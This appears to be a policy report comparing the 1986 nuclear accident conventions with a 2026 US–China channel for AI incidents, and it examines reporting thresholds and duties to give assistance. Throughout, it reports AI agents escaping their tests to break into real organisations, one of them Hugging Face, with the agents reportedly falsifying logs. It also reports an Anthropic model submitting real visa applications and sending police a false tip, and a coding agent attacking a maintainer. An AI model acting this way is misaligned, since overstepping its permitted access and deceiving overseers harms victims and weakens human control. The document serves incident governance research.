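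Anthropic's disclosure concerned several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), they broke into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests that dated back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this publicly at least three months after the first of these tests, but that doesn't show when the three organisations found out, which is the date that matters to them. The announcement came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so that attack may have led Anthropic to review its past tests.

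Swedish scientists traced the Chernobyl cloud within hours using filters and weather data. An organisation that finds an intruder in its network has no such way to trace the source, because an intruder can route its traffic through other people's computers. An organisation may also fail to detect an intruder at all. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer for information even more than Sweden depended on Moscow, and the developers in these cases were private companies.

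### The dialogue before the incidents

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. When Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

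The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the Chinese government had listed a bilateral AI dialogue among the results of the summit, without giving a date, and that the United States had made no similar statement. It called the discussion of AI and computer chips surprisingly muted. A more hopeful commentary by Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

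Trump told reporters after the summit that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. Each government thus already suspected the other of hacking it, so an accidental intrusion by an AI agent could easily look deliberate.

None of the three sets of incidents was public in May, so they cannot be why the governments started talking about AI. Anthropic's earliest faulty tests had already taken place, but the company did not disclose them until July. The Australian and Hugging Face intrusions had not happened yet.

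US–China relations over AI worsened during the summer. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless".

### The American proposal and the agreement of 25 September

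Twelve days later, on 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue was now established and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

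China accepted within the week, though the result was nearly overlooked. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, updated its article *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) on the afternoon of 25 September. The article's summary says that the leaders had finished their summit "without a formal AI agreement". The White House published its fact sheet late that night, Washington time, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a list of eight results on 26 September.

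The two documents describe the incident channel in almost the same words. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The seventh item in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". Both documents also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026".

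SI stands for super intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to the fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted at length, the two leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list contains no such agreement, and Trump had written only that Xi "seemed to like" the term. When asked about it, the Chinese ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "AI".

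The disagreement is harmless as long as American officials use "SI" to mean AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an agent that gets into a health insurance portal is not one. If the two sides ever write down which incidents count, they will have to agree on what the term covers.

Chinese ministries classified the AI dialogue differently. The Foreign Ministry lists AI separately from the trade results, but on 28 September the Commerce Ministry counted the agreement on AI among the outcomes of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing the Commerce Ministry's statement, reports that Bessent and He set up the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held its first session. The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI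 governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had little interest in that and said at the weekend that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The link to trade helped the two sides reach agreement quickly, since officials were meeting anyway and the leaders needed results to announce. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a government that breaks off trade talks over tariffs or rare earths might let the AI talks lapse too. In 1986, by contrast, governments could quarrel about almost anything else while the IAEA kept passing on messages.

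The Chinese list ends with a separate promise to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. If an AI system interfered with military networks, officials could use either of two new lines, one under the trade negotiators and one under the military.

### Bessent's account of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said it would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. He added that cooperation would not mean their interests always matched.

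Bessent's reference to a government's own models suggests that the country whose company built the model would have to send a message, much as the Notification Convention puts the duty on the state with jurisdiction or control over the reactor. That is simple enough when OpenAI runs its agents on its own computers, but less so when Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country ran a Chinese model and it attacked an American hospital, China would probably know less about the attack than the United States did.

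The period before the next summit was difficult. China was considering export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of concern that the technology might escape control. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Alleged chip smuggling to China was also under scrutiny.

The AI talks continued. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to allow the talks. Chan said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

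### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue, although the Chinese ministry had announced a session for that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

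Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they had not gone into the definition of "minimum". The Trump quotes in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) support only a shared opinion, although the article presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails. The same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

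Bessent later told CNBC about a more specific understanding, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, neither side included it in any written statement after the meeting. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but is known only from Bessent's account of a private conversation. In 1986 the nuclear-weapon states also made only spoken promises about weapons accidents, but they made them in front of other delegations, which could quote the minutes.

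### The channel in December 2026

In early December 2026 there was no public sign that the channel was operating. Bessent still described it as a plan on 10 November, and neither he nor Trump announced in their accounts of Shenzhen that it had opened. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

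Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers without announcing it. That might be enough for a military hotline, because the armed forces at both ends know about it. But a channel for AI incidents depends on companies, which will be the first to learn of most incidents and need to know which office to call. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said in September that the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", which suggests he expected a slow start.

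#### Which events count

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Bessent's September proposal covered events that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger, while Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare intrusion would have fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

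The channel would not have helped Australia, which has no part in it. The Hugging Face attack took place between two American companies, so China might have had no reason to expect a call. The agreement covers the two countries with the most powerful models but not the other countries those models might harm. Under a similar agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1986, Sweden would have had to hope that Washington passed on what Moscow had told it.

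#### Who answers

Vice-Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead the talks, but they will not staff a telephone line overnight. Triolo suggested that technical staff would have to run the channel, possibly at the national AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders. If both are right, the staff at each end will need instructions on which incidents to pass to their superiors. The 1986 conventions settled the staffing question by requiring contact points that are available around the clock.

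Naming an office to take calls does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In 1999, after American aircraft had mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials were unable to reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had working lines of communication by then, but its officials were angry and chose not to use one.

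#### How fast a message has to come

No deadline for notification has been made public, not even a loose one like the Notification Convention's "forthwith". The incidents of 2026 show that a short deadline would be hard to meet. Triolo pointed out that both governments first need domestic rules that make the large AI companies report serious incidents. Even with such rules, Washington could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face attack before 20 July, because OpenAI had not established until then, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were responsible.

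A warning that arrives after a week is too late to help the victim stop a three-day intrusion, but it could still prevent a misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche made this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, according to AFP. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The useful message in that situation may be an answer to the other government's question, and the official answering must be able to find out quickly what an American or Chinese company's agents have been doing.

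This makes the channel closer to Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons than to the Notification Convention. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions the comparison with the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. A better comparison is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could risk a nuclear war. Its purpose was to stop the other side from drawing the wrong conclusion, not to help neighbouring countries protect their food from contamination.

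LaRoche's argument has a weakness that the drafters of the 1986 conventions did not have to worry about. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim that an AI agent had acted on its own, and the other side would have few means of checking. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries need only recognise that both are vulnerable, and do not have to trust each other first. He is right about setting up the channel, but believing what the other side reports through it would take either trust or evidence, such as an agent's records, which a company and its government may not want to show to a rival.

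### How far the incidents led to the agreement

The incidents may explain why the US–China talks on AI produced an incident channel, though not why the talks took place, since the two governments had already discussed AI in May and, under Biden, two years earlier. In May the Chinese announced a general dialogue and the Americans announced nothing. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed its own intrusions, the Americans came with a proposal for notifications. Bessent also said that future talks could deal with autonomous agents that nobody can control, a description that fits what happened in July.

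This is an inference from the order of events. Bessent was also concerned about the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, a danger that none of the intrusions had demonstrated. The Australian case can hardly have had much influence, because Australia had learned of it only ten days before the proposal.

The diplomatic calendar is a rival explanation. Xi was about to make his first visit to Washington in more than a decade, and both sides wanted something to announce. The leaders had no solution to their dispute over chips, and the accusations about distillation were two weeks old. An incident line put neither side at a disadvantage in the race to build better models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. The intrusions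 might have led only to more statements if no summit had been planned. The summit would probably have produced a dialogue anyway, but it is harder to see why anyone would have asked for an incident line in particular if the intrusions had not happened.

The incidents probably mattered less in Beijing, because all of them involved American models and China had wanted a dialogue since May. The American position was somewhat like the Soviet one in 1986. The accidents had started in the United States, and its government, like Gorbachev, proposed a warning system. The comparison is limited, because the American government did not own the systems and had not spent months hiding anything.

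The United States and China reached their agreement on 25 September 2026, 74 days after the end of the Hugging Face attack. That was less than half the 153 days between the Chernobyl accident and the adoption of the two conventions on 26 September 1986. But the 2026 agreement was a single sentence, not a finished treaty like each of the conventions. It is closer to the IAEA Board's decision in May 1986 to have the conventions drafted. The agency's staff had working texts ready within two months of that decision, whereas two months after the agreement in Washington, neither government had published draft rules for the channel.

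## What an AI notification and assistance agreement would have to settle

The sentence Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 leaves open nearly everything the 1986 conventions specify: which events a state must report, what the report contains, and what help a state can request. Researchers have proposed answers for AI, and a few places have laws that partly address these questions. Most of this work covers companies reporting to their own governments, so it would need some adapting for use between governments.

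### Reporting before any harm

The Notification Convention requires a warning once a release that could cross a border is likely, even if no one has been harmed yet. For AI, the closest equivalent is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. The developer may notice the theft the same day but will not see what the thieves do with the copy.

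Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a rule that waits for confirmed harm would usually produce a report too late. The research paper behind that article, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), names three conditions that together justify reporting before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the danger and the damage. The paper's precedent is the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

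The AI laws examined mostly require harm before an event counts as a reportable incident. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

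In October 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance that goes further. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains its central term, the control incident, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so defeats the limits its operator had set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic test model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The guidance also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

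This definition is too narrow for an international agreement because it leaves out cases where an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions. A hospital whose network the agent has entered needs the same warning whether or not the agent was tricked. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their own test because officials can rarely establish it when they first assess an event. Intent is what a rival government most wants to know, so the notification should cover it, but the duty to notify should not depend on it. The definition is also too broad, because a duty to report every control incident would oblige Washington to tell Beijing about failures inside American laboratories that affected nobody else, and Washington would probably refuse.

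One proposed compromise, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, is to require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep reports of near misses voluntary. The 1986 delegates similarly made notification of weapons accidents optional. This compromise has the same drawback, because near misses are the events a company or a government would most like to keep to itself.

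In 1986, Italy, Austria and Switzerland wanted states to give notice whenever they took emergency measures at home. The AI version of this rule would require notice whenever a developer shuts down a model or a test because of what the model did. The rule transfers less well to AI because outsiders can see an evacuation, but only a company's staff can see that an internal test has been stopped.

### Ortega's three-phase regime

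Any threshold must also be usable by tired staff who are not experts on the system under threat. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Ortega (2025) objects in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that a company's response team may be unable to judge what is plausible if, for example, the target is a water treatment plant and nobody on duty knows about water treatment.

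He would have companies do most of this thinking in advance. In the first phase of his regime, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a company has claimed that its model cannot help a technically skilled amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using the model to prepare an attack on an electricity substation. The company would have an incident to report even if the attack never caused a power cut.

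In the second phase the company tells a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after the discovery, through an emergency telephone line or a standard form. The agency coordinates containment if necessary. Ortega took the deadline from American rules, which give nuclear plants between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on severity, and laboratories 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. In the third phase the agency investigates the cause, with access to the company's documents and the model, and can order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

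Ortega recognizes that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, because each claim creates something to report. He suggests that the agency review the cases before release and insist on broad claims, such as "no unacceptable cyber risk". That would help, but he doesn't specify how strong the evidence against a claim has to be. He also limits the regime to publicly released models, so it would have missed the worst intrusions of 2026, which happened during companies' own tests.

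Only the company and its own government would have the document, so other governments could not tell whether an event had met the threshold. The Notification Convention has the same weakness, because the state that has the accident judges its significance. Exchanging the documents would solve the problem, but they describe in detail what each model can do, and neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other that information.

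### The eight-criterion test

Gomez and colleagues designed their test to decide what international response an event needs. It puts each event in one of three groups: *escalate*, where countries need to coordinate a response; *alert*, where they share information or offer support; and *discard*.

Officials use the first two criteria to filter events, asking whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls into an excluded field, such as military use. Under the third, a few kinds of event go straight to *escalate*: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Under the fourth, officials group events that share a root cause and assess them together. The fifth covers what kind of harm has occurred and whether it reaches the fourth of five levels of severity. The sixth concerns whether containment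 needs other countries, and the seventh whether permanent damage in one country affects another. The eighth covers near misses that reveal a weakness other developers or countries may share.

The researchers tried the test on ten cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian campaign of AI-generated fake news; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
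| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with about 1.5 million access tokens; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed a role for AI; Israeli military targeting systems; a school shooting before which OpenAI allegedly failed to pass on warning signs |

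Most of these verdicts look sensible, but the researchers chose the cases and applied the test themselves, with no independent verdict for comparison. They concede that other assessors might decide differently. Their account of two cases is also hard to follow. They say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity criterion once grouped, but also that neither reached the fourth level in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. The assessors' judgement seems to have decided both cases.

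The military case was out of scope because the test, which has no military exclusion of its own, adopts those in existing law. A treaty built on the test would therefore not cover military AI, much as the duty to notify does not cover nuclear weapons.

The exercise was more useful as a check on the laws. Besides the requirement of confirmed harm, Gomez and colleagues found three other design patterns that miss incidents. One is assessing events one at a time, which misses harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, and no single image would have met a high threshold. EU rules already address this problem for banks by requiring them to combine IT failures that have the same cause.

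Other thresholds are impossible to apply quickly, such as whether an event infringed EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53 uses figures that anyone can check, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, but they are so high that a damaging breach affecting 10,000 people would fall below them. The EU's banking rules use more moderate figures, including 100,000 affected clients, disruption for over 24 hours and effects in at least two member states. Similar figures would suit an AI treaty better than the word "significance", at least for attacks on services.

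The last pattern is harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure such harm continuously and report abnormal changes. An emergency treaty is the wrong place to fill this gap in regulation, because no foreign official needs to act on the figure immediately. Regular national reports, like those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, would suit such harm better.

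### Reporting duties at home

An AI treaty could copy the phrase "jurisdiction or control" from the Notification Convention, and the United States would then answer for OpenAI. In 1986, however, governments already licensed and inspected their reactors, so they could require the operators to tell them about accidents. In early December 2026 the equivalent duties for AI were patchy:

| Place | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline after discovery |
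|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No specific legal duty | – | – |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
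| China | Network operators | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The gap in American reporting law matters most for the channel, because all the known intrusions involved American models. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish-language commentary by Lee and Hedlin, notes that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

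The White House has talked as if AI companies had a duty to disclose. After Anthropic reported the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just created, called disclosure and repair a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force first met formally on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a reporting system for the companies and did not discuss new laws or rules.

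By mid-November the task force had moved from threats to incentives. To encourage companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, it urged government agencies to limit for 12 months the companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Michael was still working on the reporting procedures.

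A voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September sets no reporting deadlines either. The signatories have promised to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Congress may act once the Democrats, who won both houses in November, take over in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states could move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). State action would produce more reports, but they might not reach the federal government. California's law allows officials to pass reports on to it but does not require them to.

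The EU's duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Under the voluntary code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of model weights. The code goes further on stolen weights than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

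Chinese officials can demand information from companies more easily. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, recently began requiring safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But it shares oversight with several ministries, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes with no authority to inspect a company's records. China's reporting deadlines are the shortest in the table, but they come from network security rules, so a company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computers could argue that the deadlines don't apply because its own network is working normally.

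Every deadline in the table runs from discovery, which is a weakness because a company that notices an incident late can also report it late. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Any of the American deadlines would have allowed that, although the police had held a false report for over two months. Gomez and colleagues call the wider problem detection asymmetry: for most kinds of incident, the developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger, and they have the least reason to report it. A useful law would therefore have to make companies look for incidents, for instance by keeping tamper-resistant logs and searching them regularly. The October guidance recommends such logs but cannot require them.

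### What a message can safely contain

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An AI message can give away much more than a nuclear one, because wind and radiation readings do not help anyone build a better reactor. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had broken into a bank through a previously unknown flaw, Beijing would learn that the model can find such flaws, and would also learn of a flaw that other banks might not have repaired.

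The 1986 solution of two messages would help here. The first message could report that an AI system had entered certain computers at a certain time, that the access was not deliberate, and whether the system was still running. The owners of those computers also need the network addresses and accounts the system used, to find its traces. None of this requires a description of the model. Ortega's regime divides the information in much the same way. The company's first notice contains a short account of the incident, the countermeasures taken and what the company knows about any attacker. The full record of the model's inputs and outputs comes weeks later, and only the company's own government sees it.

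Rival AI companies already have some practice in sharing safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how they use the agreement. Governments might be able to share the first two kinds of information. The third would reveal what each side's best models can do, so the United States and China are least likely to share it.

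A candid report also creates legal risk. It records what failed and when engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A treaty would need a comparable limit on disclosure, but a looser one than the 1986 confidentiality clause, because a government that receives an AI warning must be able to pass it on to the hospital or power company concerned.

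### What help would consist of

After a nuclear accident, foreign experts travel to the country where it happened. After an AI incident, a country that had nothing to do with the system may need help, and most of that help would have to come from the developer's country. Only the developer can stop its agents, close the accounts behind an attack and search its records for every other computer the agents entered. An assistance agreement would have to oblige governments to get this done quickly for foreign victims.

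Ortega gives an example in which a criminal uses a company's model to write convincing fake emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company blocks the criminal's devices and notifies the government six hours after discovering the misuse. The government agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened, helps protect the staff from further emails and gives the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days later it starts investigating how the criminal got past the model's safeguards, and then makes all developers test for the same weakness. If an attack had already brought the grid down, the agency would help coordinate repairs.

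The warning and the blocking would work across borders without anyone travelling, but sending expert teams would be more difficult. An engineer who repairs a network learns how its owners defend it, so China would be very unlikely to let an American team into a power station's control system, or the United States a Chinese one. Between rivals, help would probably mean software patches, lists of traces to look for and tools that local staff run themselves. Smaller countries that lack specialists might welcome a visiting team. For them, the IAEA's register of national experts and laboratories would be a good model, but AI has no comparable body to run one.

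Governments have also had little practice with AI incidents. The American cybersecurity agency held its first exercise for them in 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to SecurityWeek. In May 2026 two officials at the US standards agency were still "sketching the problem space" of adding AI to existing emergency plans (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The US government's main centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin. On that budget, the US centre could not send many teams abroad.

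Shutting off access does nothing once people can run a model on their own computers, as they can with many Chinese models and with stolen weights posted online. Ortega leaves open who would have to report an incident with such a model. One answer is to take more care before release. A framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the research group Concordia, which Lee and Hedlin recommend as a template, sorts models into those that are safe to publish, those that need a staged or restricted release, and those that a company should hold back until a review. After publication, the only help left is to repair the computers that the model might attack.

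The conventions' rules on money would suit AI badly. Countries that help may charge the country that asks, so Australia could have to pay for American help against an American company's agent. Luxembourg called an arrangement of this kind unfair in 1986. A simple improvement would be to make information from the developer's records free in every case and leave the cost of teams and equipment to negotiation.

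### The Hugging Face attack under two thresholds

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the choice of threshold for notification matters. A threshold modelled on the Notification Convention might require a state to notify others when an AI system under its jurisdiction has gained, or is likely to gain, unauthorised access to computers, and the effects have crossed or may cross a border in a way that could be significant for another state's security.

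OpenAI's agents clearly met the first part. The second part is doubtful, because both companies were American. But developers in many countries download models and data from Hugging Face, and a file the agents had altered could have carried malicious code abroad. When OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July, American officials would have had to ask whether this could have happened. The agents had reportedly falsified logs, so nobody could have ruled it out quickly. A cautious government would have sent a warning, but a reluctant one could have said it knew of no effect abroad. It would have been hard to prove wrong, as Russia was after the ruthenium cloud of 2017.

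The eight criteria give a firmer answer. The right-hand column adds what became public later about the Australian Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests:

| Criterion | On 20 July | After 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Excluded field | No | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Arguable: loss of developer control | Arguable |
| 4. Shared cause with other events | None known | Probably: agents had left their tests at two companies |
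| 5. Severe harm | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| 6. Containment needs other countries | Not clearly | Yes, one victim was Australian |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | None known | None known |
| 8. Weakness that others may share | Yes | Yes |

The choice between *escalate* and *alert* depends on the third criterion. Agents that were meant to work in isolation had attacked a real company together, which most people would call a loss of control. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the agents to hack, that they chose the wrong target and that it could still switch them off. Gomez and colleagues gave only an *alert* to the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer, so an agent's misbehaviour alone is evidently not enough for *escalate*. Even on OpenAI's reading, the eighth criterion requires an *alert*, because other developers' tests might have the same fault, as Anthropic's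 did.

The convention's threshold depends on an event's effects on other countries, while the eight criteria also take into account what the event revealed. The convention's threshold would let the United States keep quiet about a failure that other governments and laboratories could have learned from. The eight criteria would require it to tell foreign governments, possibly including China's, that the isolation of agents at a leading American laboratory had failed. American officials would find an agreement with the convention's threshold much easier to sign.

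The convention's approach works a little better for the Medicare intrusion. The agent entered a foreign government's system, so it clearly crossed a border, and only the "significance" of the event is open to dispute. Because no theft of patient records was reported, an American official could still have called the event insignificant. An agreement could close this gap by making any unauthorised entry into a government's computers reportable, whatever the agent did there.

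Neither threshold would have produced a warning about Hugging Face before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. The victim found the attack first, so the quickest useful rule would start with the victim. When a government reports an intrusion that looks like the work of an AI agent, other governments would have to make their developers search their logs and answer within a few days. This would not have helped Australia, which had not reported an intrusion. Australia needed a second rule requiring any developer that traces an intrusion to its own agents to check its earlier tests immediately for other intrusions.

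## Whether a serious AI accident would bring a fast agreement

Washington and Beijing could take much of the wording of an incident agreement from existing proposals, but by early December 2026 they had published no draft. Some writers on AI policy expect that only an accident will end such delays. They call such an accident a "warning shot", meaning an event that makes a much larger danger believable without being a global catastrophe itself. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, gives the example of a rogue AI system that shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it. It is far from clear that governments would respond to such a blackout as quickly as they did to Chernobyl.

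### The case for a fast agreement

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London research institute Chatham House, gives the fullest version of the argument. It first explains why there is no agreement now. The United States has many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, so it gains nothing from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. A crisis would not remove either objection, but it would make inaction more damaging. Leaders would have less time to decide, governments that normally block agreements would find that harder, and cooperation would look like a way out. The paper claims only that a major crisis "can" have this effect, and it warns that unprepared governments may end up with bad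 rules.

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that a serious AI accident would bring a fast agreement. The intrusions by American AI agents killed nobody, but they probably helped produce the agreement on an incident channel. An accident that cut off electricity or closed hospitals would put far more pressure on both governments.

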